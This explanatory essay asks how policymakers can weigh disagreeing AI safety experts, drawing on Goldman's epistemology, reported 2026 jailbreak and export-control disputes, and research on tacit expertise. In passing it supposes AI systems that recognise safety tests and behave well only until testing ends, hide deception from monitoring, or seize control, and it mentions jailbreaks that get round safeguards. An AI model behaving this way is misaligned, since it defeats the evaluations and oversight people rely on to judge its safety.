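# How policymakers can judge whose technical safety judgment deserves trust

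## The problem of choosing between rival safety experts

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behaviour its makers did not intend. Much of the field works on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users want. Public debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a handful of companies train at great expense. Some of these companies let outside organisations evaluate their models.

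Governments have begun to decide which frontier models may reach the public, but few of the people making those decisions can assess the research themselves. They rely on experts, who disagree, sometimes about whether an entire approach to building AI is safe. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice/two-expert problem, in which a non-expert must decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert. The problem is harder in AI safety because experts rely partly on tacit judgment that they cannot fully put into words.

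### A minister and three advisers

Suppose a minister must decide whether a company may train an AI system much more powerful than any before it. Adviser A says only systems built without goals of their own are safe. Adviser B says the only safe approach is to deploy in steps, releasing a somewhat stronger system to a limited group, testing it and fixing what goes wrong before going further. Adviser C says no current method is safe and training must stop. All three have long experience, and each has read the others' work without being persuaded.

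Real groups hold roughly these views, with more qualifications than the minister hears. LawZero, a nonprofit that Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio launched in 2025, is closest to A. Bengio and his colleagues think the danger comes from agency, a system's capacity to pursue goals by acting in the world. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities attached, and would have no goals that deception or self-protection could serve. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that checks what other AI agents are about to do, so they do not rule out every system that has goals.

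Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, works much as B recommends. In April 2026 it gave its Mythos model to 12 launch partners and then to about 40 more companies. It waited until June to offer the public Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards before release. It conceded that "perfect jailbreak resistance" is probably out of reach for any developer at present (a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards). Anthropic therefore relies on several imperfect layers of defence, with monitoring to catch what gets past them. These measures guard against misuse, but B makes the larger bet that testing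 and repair will also reveal misaligned goals before they do irreparable damage.

C's counterparts are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task) with anything like present techniques and understanding. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on the book's website, describes the field as being in an "alchemy-like state", in which companies grow ever more capable machines without understanding their inner workings. Yudkowsky and Soares do not object to every use of AI, but they would not be reassured by a good test result, since they doubt that anyone yet knows what to test for.

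### What an exclusive claim implies

An exclusive claim is an expert's claim that only his or her favoured method is safe. A and B each say that one method works and the alternatives fail. C's favoured method is to stop. The minister has heard about two ways of building the system, which leaves four possibilities: both are safe, only A's is safe, only B's is safe, or neither is safe.

| System without goals | Stepwise deployment | Adviser who is right |
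|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | A |
| Unsafe | Safe | B |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | C |
| Safe | Safe | None |

At most one of the three advisers can be right. All three are wrong if both methods work, or if both fail but another existing method would succeed. The minister's probabilities for the three claims can therefore add up to no more than 100%, and a minister with no reason to prefer one adviser cannot give any of them more than a third. All three have credentials and are confident, but at least two are mistaken about the central question of their field, so the minister cannot use credentials or confidence to tell which adviser, if any, is right.

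Counting votes does not help either. B and C reject the system without goals, and A and C reject stepwise deployment. A majority vote on each method would therefore support C's conclusion, even though two of the three advisers think it is false. Any three experts who each favoured a different method would produce the same pattern of rejections, however good or bad the methods were.

Some of the disagreement may be about how much risk is acceptable. Nothing is free of risk, so "safe" has to mean that the risk falls below some limit. As an invented example, suppose a system without goals carried a 0.5% chance of catastrophe and stepwise deployment a 3% chance. If the limit is 1%, only the system without goals passes, and A is right. If it is 5%, both methods pass and no adviser is right. If it is 0.1%, both fail and C is right. Advisers who agreed on every fact could still make incompatible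 exclusive claims because they tolerated different amounts of risk. How much risk a country should accept is a political question, on which the minister has at least as much standing as the advisers. The minister could ask each adviser for an estimate of the risk and, separately, for the limit they are using.

Experts who claim that only their own method works also imply that some colleagues have spent years on methods that don't work and have failed to notice. Each side can find some support for that judgment. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name. This basic idea in AI safety holds that systems with very different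 goals will tend to seek the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with such concepts, while the safety researchers knew somewhat less about standard machine learning.

Experts who are worried about safety can say that their critics have not read the relevant research, and the critics can reply that the worried experts do not understand how the systems work. Field's survey has too few responses to settle the dispute. Only about one in ten of the people approached replied, and about ten of the respondents were safety researchers. Familiarity with the research is also weak evidence that someone is right, since people who already find an idea plausible are more likely to study it.

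Even if the minister consulted only safety specialists, much of the dispute would remain. *Big Picture AI Safety* is a set of 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024 with people who all took the risk of an AI catastrophe at least somewhat seriously. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned system seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. When asked what mistakes their own movement had made, some named its support for the leading AI companies, and others named its campaigning for a pause or its reliance on theoretical argument. Nobody from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute was available for an interview, so the group lacked C's best-known advocates.

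### Doubting a claim and doubting a person

When C says that stepwise deployment will fail, the minister may doubt this for several reasons. C may lack knowledge, for example of how developers now test models. C may also know a great deal but be overconfident, which is a fault of calibration. A well-calibrated expert states probabilities that match how often events happen, so about 80% of the things the expert calls 80% likely occur. Or C may be dishonest and misstate C's own beliefs to gain money or standing or to help a cause.

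Ignorance, overconfidence and dishonesty need different checks. A minister can expose ignorance by asking questions with known answers, but overconfidence shows only over many predictions. To judge honesty, the minister can look at an expert's interests and at whether the expert talks the same way in private as in public. An expert can also have one of these faults without the others. An adviser with shares in an AI company may be right, and one with nothing to gain may be badly informed.

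The minister could try to judge the claim instead of the person, by looking at the evidence that a method works. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend this on the book's website, where they tell readers to assess both sides' arguments for themselves and add that "the quality of argumentation mostly speaks for itself". This is good advice for a reader with the time and training, but the minister has neither and has heard three arguments that all sound competent.

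A non-expert can follow one argument for caution without the technical detail. Experts in a mature field do not disagree this much about how a machine works, so the disagreement is a sign that the field is immature, which should worry people when the machines keep getting more powerful. This argument has some force, but it does little to help a policymaker choose between the advisers. Adviser A can answer that an immature field should avoid building agents, and adviser B that an immature field learns by testing.

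### The American decisions of June 2026

In June 2026, US officials had about a day to decide which of two conflicting technical accounts of a model to believe. The dispute was over misuse, and neither side made an exclusive claim.

On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which instructed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. It assigned the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing. It also did not answer the minister's question, because a measure of hacking ability does not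 show whether a model is aligned.

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that at least five other companies also called senior officials. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

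*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two very different accounts of the same jailbreak. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and had turned up a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. One outside expert, Katie Moussouris of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had given her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

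Officials' complaints about Anthropic were largely about the company as an adviser. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that it was "overly confident", a charge of poor calibration. Sacks questioned its motives, accusing it of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the loss of trust. Anthropic had money at stake. Amazon did too, but its investment of at least $13 billion in Anthropic gave it a financial reason not to issue its warning. That makes a self-serving motive harder to see and is some reason to think Amazon was sincere, but not that it had judged the severity of the jailbreak correctly.

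In this case Anthropic could test the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. It published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. These results favour Anthropic's account, though Anthropic ran the tests itself. The company also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, so officials can say that their pressure made the model safer. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's check took 18 days and required some rival models. The minister can't run a similar check because the system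 the advisers disagree about hasn't been trained yet.

Much about the June decisions remains undisclosed. The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence. Axios did not name the five other companies. Neither Axios nor Herrera and Nolan describe any government test of Amazon's finding before the order was issued, although Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA had wanted export controls even before Fable's release. Anthropic also acknowledged that governments have no common standard for how severe a jailbreak must be before they act.

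The administration completed its voluntary testing framework that summer and kept it secret. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that when the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages and include the seven-page framework. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covers and who has been allowed to read it.

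## What a non-expert can observe about an expert

The minister cannot test a system that has not been trained yet, but can examine the advisers. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what a novice could learn by doing so, and most later philosophical work on the subject starts from his answer. He was replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. The worry already appears in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

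Goldman defines an expert as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a field than most people do and has the skill to find true answers to new questions in it. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert only knows the evidence and the leading researchers' views of it. The minister's advisers are all experts in the weaker sense, but those who are wrong about the field's main question may not be experts in the stronger sense.

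Much of what experts assert is esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot find out whether it is true. An example is "Our monitoring would catch a larger model that was deceiving us." A novice can check exoteric statements, such as "This company missed its own deadline for publishing safety tests." Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might still obtain: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

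He thinks track records may be the best of these, because a statement that only experts can assess (esoteric) can later become one that anyone can check (exoteric). In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. A novice who sees somebody get many such predictions right can infer that the person knows something, even without learning how they know it. Predictions about AI are harder to score than eclipses, and non-experts will be able to confirm C's central prediction only if the catastrophe happens. The minister can look at the other four kinds of evidence today.

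### Arguments and fluency

Goldman describes two ways a novice can gain from hearing experts argue. One is direct argumentative justification, in which the listener gains good reason to believe the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. Suppose C argues that a sufficiently capable model would recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over, so good results prove little. The minister can follow this argument, but B and C disagree about whether models of the proposed size would behave this way and whether B's monitoring would detect it. Both questions are esoteric, and the minister would have to settle them before accepting C's conclusion on the strength of the argument.

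Indirect argumentative justification is easier for the listener, who infers the experts' expertise from their performance. If B answers every objection that C raises, and C has no answer to B's, one explanation is that B knows more. The minister may then think B's conclusion is more likely to be true without having checked any of B's premises. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority and stresses that he means more than debating skill. He also suggests, more tentatively, that an expert who replies quickly and smoothly may have thought about the objection before. But he concedes that coached witnesses have the same polish, and cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it.

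Later philosophers have been more skeptical of judging experts by how they debate. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that debate performance should carry much weight, since a quack can raise and parry objections as well as a real expert. Counting only good objections and correct replies would make the test reliable, but only an expert could do that. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts also debate well. Manner is no more reliable. *Intellectual Virtue Signaling and (Non)Expert Credibility* argues that non-experts often display apparent intellectual virtues while real experts often display apparent vices. This is plausible, since experts who have answered the same bad objection many times may seem impatient.

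A minister is probably in a worse position than a juror to judge an expert. Advisers tend to reach a minister's office after years of interviews, hearings and podcasts, and people who explain themselves badly drop out along the way. The advisers who remain are all fluent, so the minister can't use fluency to tell them apart. The minister can at least remove the advantage of answering quickly by having the advisers exchange objections in writing, with a week for each reply, and keeping a list of the objections that nobody answers.

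An unanswered objection does not always count against an expert, because experts ignore some objections that are not worth their time. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* (Levy, 2026) points out that a listener who cannot tell good objections from poor ones also cannot tell a proper reply from an evasive one.

### When a second opinion adds evidence

The minister might next ask how many other experts agree with each adviser. Goldman uses probability theory to show that the value of their agreement depends on how they reached it.

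Suppose a minister thinks stepwise deployment is as likely to be safe as not, a prior probability of 0.5. An expert, X, then says it is safe. X would say this with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable X's endorsement is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 0.8/0.4, or 2. Under Bayes' rule, the minister multiplies the prior odds by this ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 2 to 1, a probability of about 0.67.

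If a second expert, Y, also endorses the claim, the ratio for both endorsements together is a product:

P(X | true) / P(X | false) × P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)

P(X | true) is the probability that X endorses the claim if it is true, and P(Y | X, true) is the probability that Y endorses it if it is true and X has endorsed it. The part after the multiplication sign is what Y adds. If Y repeats whatever X says, Y endorses the claim with probability 1 whether it is true or false, so that part equals 1 and the minister's estimate stays at 0.67. Y also adds nothing by agreeing with X 80% of the time, or 40%, as long as the rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X.

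Now suppose Y does some checking and, once X has endorsed the claim, would agree with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. Y's agreement then multiplies the odds by 1.5, which brings them to 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

| Second expert who agrees with X | Chance of agreeing if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio added | Minister's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
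| Follower | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Partly independent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Fully independent, as good as X | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.80 |

The partly independent expert agrees with X more often than the fully independent one, but that agreement is weaker evidence that X is right, because the partly independent expert is also much more likely to agree when X is wrong.

These differences grow with the number of experts. Endorsements from ten independent experts of X's quality would raise the minister's confidence in a claim from 0.5 to 0.999, while endorsements from one such expert and nine followers would raise it only to 0.67. A minority can even outweigh a majority. An expert like X rejects a true claim with probability 0.2 and a false one with probability 0.6, so a rejection counts 3 to 1 against the claim. If three independent experts endorse a claim and a fourth rejects it along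 with nine followers, the odds are still 8 to 3 in its favour, a probability of 0.73, although ten of the thirteen reject it.

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that judging by how many experts take each side is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can add something. He says Goldman's formal argument needs an illegitimate assumption, and he ends with a qualified defence of counting experts.

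A follower could add evidence through the choice of whom to follow. Suppose the minister does not know whether X is a strong expert, who endorses true claims with probability 0.9 and false ones with probability 0.1, or a useless one, who endorses either kind with probability 0.5. If the minister thinks these equally likely, X's endorsement alone raises the probability of the claim from 0.5 to 0.7. Y has never studied the claim but has worked beside X for years, and would defer to a strong expert 80% of the time and to a useless one 20% of the time. When the minister learns that Y defers to X, the probability rises to 0.82, because Y's deference is evidence that X is a strong expert. Goldman's calculation for the blind follower omits this evidence because it treats Y's choice of whom to follow as given.

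Policymakers mostly see expert agreement about AI in open letters and surveys. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The statement cannot help the minister choose between A and B, because people so close to each of them could sign it.

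Even if a letter made a more precise claim, its signatures would not be fully independent evidence. Many AI researchers trained under the same few professors, work for the same few companies or depend on the same few donors, and people who sign a letter often know who has already signed. If hundreds of them hold a view only because of one influential paper, their signatures together are no stronger evidence than the paper itself. A private survey stops respondents from copying one another as they answer, but it doesn't remove the influence of shared training. The same limits apply to sceptics about AI risk, who also have teachers and employers in common.

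When several experts sign a letter, a policymaker can ask how each of them came to agree with it. Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can add weight to the first's. The second expert may reach the conclusion independently, for example by running a separate experiment. Or the second expert may listen to the first's reasons, look for flaws the first never considered, and be satisfied that those objections fail. A signatory who can name the experiment, or an objection that nearly stopped him or her from signing, adds more than one who read the letter and found it sensible.

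### Credentials and the esteem of peers

Goldman treats degrees, posts and accreditations as another form of agreement, because established experts grant them to people who have mastered the field's methods and accept its basic facts. These credentials help to exclude impostors, but they don't help the minister choose between genuine experts who disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have since warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and LeCun has dismissed such fears. Levy finds well-credentialed people on both sides of other persistent disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, helped the campaign to cast doubt on climate science.

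Finer measures of standing, such as citations, publications and honours, have their own faults. Grundmann points out that controversial papers and survey articles attract extra citations, and that reviewers often accept a paper because it is important and well argued, without agreeing with it. Honours reflect past work. Peter Duesberg, for example, was a famous virologist before he began to deny that HIV causes AIDS.

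Burgman and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested whether esteem predicts accuracy. They asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, and then scored the answers. The experts were consistent about who would do well, but their rankings predicted actual performance poorly. Cooke and colleagues (2008) used data from earlier risk studies that had scored experts on questions with known answers. Weighting the experts by their place in professional networks worked better than weighting them equally in most cases, although the combined judgments were sometimes very badly calibrated. Reputation seems to carry some information, at least in some fields, but neither study tested AI researchers.

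Even honest researchers with full access to one another's records can end up esteeming the wrong people. In *Track Records*, the philosopher Alice Huang simulated a community of researchers estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. Each researcher tossed the coin once a round and updated on the result, some less skilfully than others, and everyone could see how accurate the others' predictions had been. When the researchers rated one another but formed their beliefs independently, esteem soon tracked accuracy. When they also moved their beliefs towards those of the people with the best records, esteem tracked accuracy much less well, and the community was less accurate on average than when its members formed their beliefs independently.

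This happened because a few researchers did well on their first tosses by chance, and the others copied their errors. Accuracy improved greatly when everyone waited for 50 tosses before listening to others. The weaker link between esteem and accuracy is partly harmless, since researchers whose beliefs have converged differ little in accuracy, but the loss of accuracy is harmful. Huang quotes Coady's later remark that experts can usually recognise other experts, and the simulation gives conditions under which they would struggle to. The model is very simple, with six possible answers and one coin, but AI safety resembles it in having short track records and a few famous people whom everyone reads.

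### Money, jobs and loyalties

Goldman says that if a novice has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other and nothing else to go on, the novice should trust the unbiased one. Evidence of bias is often among the easiest to get, and it matters even when nobody is lying. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs (economic analyses, according to its title). It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies.

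The gap does not prove that money changed anyone's conclusions, because companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they expect to do well. Either way, another favourable company-funded study is weak evidence for the drug, since 95% of company-funded studies avoided an unfavourable conclusion. A company-funded study that went against its sponsor's interest would deserve attention.

In AI, every camp has something to gain from its own position. A developer gains if officials believe that stepwise deployment works, and its researchers often own shares in it. Some critics say developers also profit from talk of danger, because it makes their products sound powerful and can lead to rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Safety groups raise money from donors who fear a catastrophe, and a researcher there who decided that the danger was small would be arguing against their own job. A nonprofit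 like LawZero needs donors who believe both that agents are dangerous and that its alternative can be built. Writers who have publicly predicted doom have reputations tied to that prediction. Some sceptics work for companies that would lose money under regulation, and others have devoted their careers to a technology they would rather not think of as lethal.

Goldman's rule helps only where one side is clearly more compromised than the other, and Levy doubts that a novice can tell. He notes that academic scientists depend on grants and prestige, and that it takes knowledge of a field to see which of these pressures distort its results. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole field than about one person's bias, because the experts who might corroborate a claim or award credentials would share it. He suggests that a research community might habitually exaggerate its evidence to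 outsiders to protect its funding. The minister can give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest, as when B reports that a safeguard failed or C admits that a test result was reassuring.

Employees are well placed to make such statements about their companies, but outsiders can struggle to judge what happens when they do. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

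The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models, and that talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The company has its standing with regulators and investors to protect, and the researchers have their reputations and careers. Both accounts may also be partly true, since people can break a disclosure rule while raising a real concern. To find out, the minister would have to read the policies and the messages. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make silence from the remaining staff less informative. Silence is some evidence that employees are not worried if worried employees usually speak up. But if they expect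 to lose their jobs for speaking up, they will keep quiet whether or not they are worried, and the likelihood ratio of their silence moves towards 1.

### Lindemann and Tizard

In the spring of 1942, Winston Churchill had to choose between two eminent scientists who disagreed about bombing Germany. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and close friend of Churchill's, calculated that British bombers could make roughly a third of Germans homeless within about eighteen months. Henry Tizard, a chemist who had chaired the committee that backed radar before the war, thought the figures were far too high.

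C. P. Snow, a novelist and former civil servant who admired Tizard, told the story in *Science and Government* (1961) as a disaster of misplaced trust. By his account, Tizard thought Lindemann's estimate of the houses destroyed was five times too high, the physicist Patrick Blackett independently concluded it was six times too high, and a survey after the war found it was ten times too high. Churchill sided with Lindemann, who was his friend, and some called Tizard a defeatist.

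Historians have since shown that the Air Ministry ordered attacks on whole city areas in February 1942, before Lindemann wrote his paper in March, so his paper strengthened an existing policy. Tizard told Lindemann that he did not fundamentally oppose the bombing, but he doubted that there would be enough aircraft, or that enough bombs would hit their targets, to produce the promised result.

The two men's recent records did not favour Tizard either. In June 1940 he doubted that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets, while Lindemann took the evidence to Churchill, and British aircraft then found the beams. In 1941 Lindemann prompted a study of bombing photographs, which found that only about one in three crews that claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

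Most of Goldman's signs would have left Churchill undecided or misled him. Both men had distinguished careers, both offered calculations, and neither stood to make money. Tizard had been right about radar and wrong about the beams. The best evidence available to a non-expert was that Blackett had independently calculated an answer similar to Tizard's. Churchill could also have asked each man for the numbers behind his estimate, and he could have checked some of them without judging anybody's physics. For example, he could have asked the people who ran the factories how many bombers they would deliver.

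### The case for giving up, and a reply

Levy argues that philosophers should abandon the novice/two-expert problem. He accepts that Goldman's signs are good and that people use them. But he denies that someone who is truly at a loss can use them to find out whom to trust, because applying each one properly takes expertise the novice lacks. For instance, scientists rightly rely on one another's data and theories, so a novice must know how much deference is normal in a field before judging whether its consensus is independent enough. Levy also argues that disputes the signs could settle tend to end early, writing of track records, "Were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now."

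A novice who judges between experts does something close to epistemic trespassing, the philosophers' term for an expert in one field passing judgment on another. In Levy's view, signs of expertise only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust the professors it appoints, but a person who starts by trusting a bad source can check credentials just as carefully and still go wrong. Levy would rather improve the environment in which people judge experts, so that sources that look reliable are reliable. He compares this with the trade associations and stock exchanges that arose when buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

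*Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares Goldman's list with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess what others tell them. People already look at past performance, majority opinion and the speaker's incentives, much as Goldman recommends, yet large groups end up believing climate change deniers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has systematically studied how novices choose experts.

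Simpson and Handfield's *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism* (2025) is a reply to Levy's earlier book *Bad Beliefs* (2022), which defended the stronger view that it is rational to defer to the authorities in one's own community with relatively little questioning. They agree with Levy that improving people's surroundings does more good than teaching them to reason better. But somebody has to decide which sources are credible, and that person will often not be an expert in the field. If non-experts could never judge experts, nobody could carry out Levy's programme.

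They also think novices can make some of these judgments without technical knowledge. In their example, a cult leader names the day the world will end. When that day passes, the leader uses complicated astronomy to explain why the right date is a year later. A follower who cannot check the astronomy can still see that something is wrong.

The cult leader is easy to judge because he named a date and it passed. The minister's advisers have offered nothing so definite. Grundmann advises novices to trust working scientists in general and then side with a large consensus among them, but this does not help when the scientists are split. In his 2026 article, Levy argues that a layperson can rely on experts without seeing every objection answered, provided that the experts would have answered a good objection by now. That requires experts who reliably take up good objections and change their minds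 when they should. In AI safety, each camp says that the others have ignored its best objections for years, so the minister cannot assume this.

Levy is probably right about a minister who only listens. But ministers have powers that his novice, reading the news and wondering whom to believe, lacks. They can pay for an independent calculation like Blackett's, require companies to show their test results to outsiders, protect employees who report problems, and make advisers write down what they expect before a result comes in.

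## Tacit research judgment and when it can be trusted

A minister can require advisers to write down their predictions, but the advisers may be unable to explain them. Experienced researchers often sense that an experiment will fail, or that a result is too good to be true, before they can explain what is wrong. AI researchers call this skill research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results.

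### Skill without an explanation

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts with cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how. In his account, people using a skill attend to the whole task and rely on details they are not attending to. Their knowledge is tacit to the extent that they cannot say what those details are. For example, people recognise a friend's face by features they could hardly describe. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film of him walking about. Much scientific training teaches this kind of knowledge. Medical students can read lists of symptoms, but they learn to recognise a disease by examining patients under a teacher's guidance.

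People can also be wrong about how their own skill works. Polanyi cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after some of the syllables. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right moments, but they named the wrong syllables when asked how they knew it was coming. A safety researcher might likewise have good judgment and explain it badly. If a critic refutes the researcher's stated reasons for thinking that a test will catch deception, the researcher may still be right about the test.

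An adviser who gives no reasons isn't necessarily relying on tacit judgment. The adviser may know the reasons but have promised an employer not to reveal them, in which case the minister can arrange confidential access. Another adviser may have an argument that nobody has yet asked for in full, and should be able to produce it in a week. Judgment is tacit if the adviser still can't explain it when given both permission and time. Confidence is a feeling that people can have with or without skill.

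### Doing the work and speaking the language

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Collins and Evans based a classification of expertise on tacit knowledge. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise can talk fluently with those who do the work, but cannot do it themselves. They learn by spending a long time with specialists, as Harry Collins did with gravitational-wave physicists. In a 2006 test, Collins and one of these physicists wrote answers to the same questions, and nine other specialists read both sets. Seven could not tell which set was the physicist's, and two wrongly chose Collins's.

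Reading gives people weaker kinds of knowledge. The notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) list "primary source knowledge", which people get from a field's own papers and which may leave them unaware of what the field considers important. A minister's aide who reads safety papers has this kind of knowledge. An aide who spends two years among the researchers could learn which results they trust and which they quietly ignore, and would notice if B described a disputed finding as settled. The aide would still need someone who could run the experiment to find out whether the finding was correct.

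*Defending Expertise*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that all contributory experts also have interactional expertise, so they can usually do both within their own specialty. Outside it, they depend on conversation like everyone else. Collins told Physics World that nobody in a big collaboration can have every technical skill it needs. The minister's advisers are in a similar position. If C works on theory, C may know B's testing methods only from talking to people who use them, so C's dismissal of those methods would draw on much less practice than C's own research does.

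A review in American Scientist objects that the classification works less well when several specialties compete than when one is clearly the relevant one. The criticism is fair and applies to AI safety. An aide who learned the subject only from A's colleagues would learn to tell the stronger members of that group from the weaker, but would probably also pick up the group's low opinion of B and C. The minister would do better with aides who had spent time in different camps.

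### When intuition deserves trust

An aide needs some way to tell a skilled hunch from an unskilled one. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked on this problem together for several years, expecting to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition is often wrong, while Klein had studied people who rely on it successfully, such as fire crew commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they ended up agreeing about most of what mattered.

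They treat intuition as recognition. Something in a situation serves as a cue, and the cue brings back what the person has learned from similar situations. Skilled intuition can therefore develop only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning that things a person could notice have a stable relationship to what happens next.
2. The person has had long practice, with feedback that is both rapid and unequivocal.

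Nurses in neonatal intensive care met both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but they could not say how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified a range of cues they were using. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which were then used in a training programme.

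A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. Poker players never know the next card, but good decisions win often enough for them to learn. Kahneman and Klein think experience doesn't help with long-range political forecasting because events are too complex. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback, in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls wicked environments. An early twentieth-century physician believed he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues. He was usually right because he spread the disease himself by not washing his hands between patients.

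Confidence does not show whether someone has met these conditions. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but training school results showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Skill at one task is also weak evidence of skill at another. Auditors, for example, may be expert at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals.

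Meeting both conditions makes skill possible but does not guarantee it. Baseball scouts see many players and learn how their careers turn out, yet many scouts have given too much weight to a player's looks. The conditions are still useful to policymakers, who can check them without knowing any of the cues. They can ask how many times an adviser has made this kind of judgment, how soon the result came in, and whether that result could have shown the adviser to be wrong.

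### Judging experiments

The answers depend on what the adviser is judging. The result of a single experiment often arrives within days. Jaffe and Sherburn gave researchers at most 120 hours for a series of experiments, though they chose tasks for their quick feedback. Someone who runs 20 experiments a year will have seen 400 results after 20 years, which is a good deal of practice.

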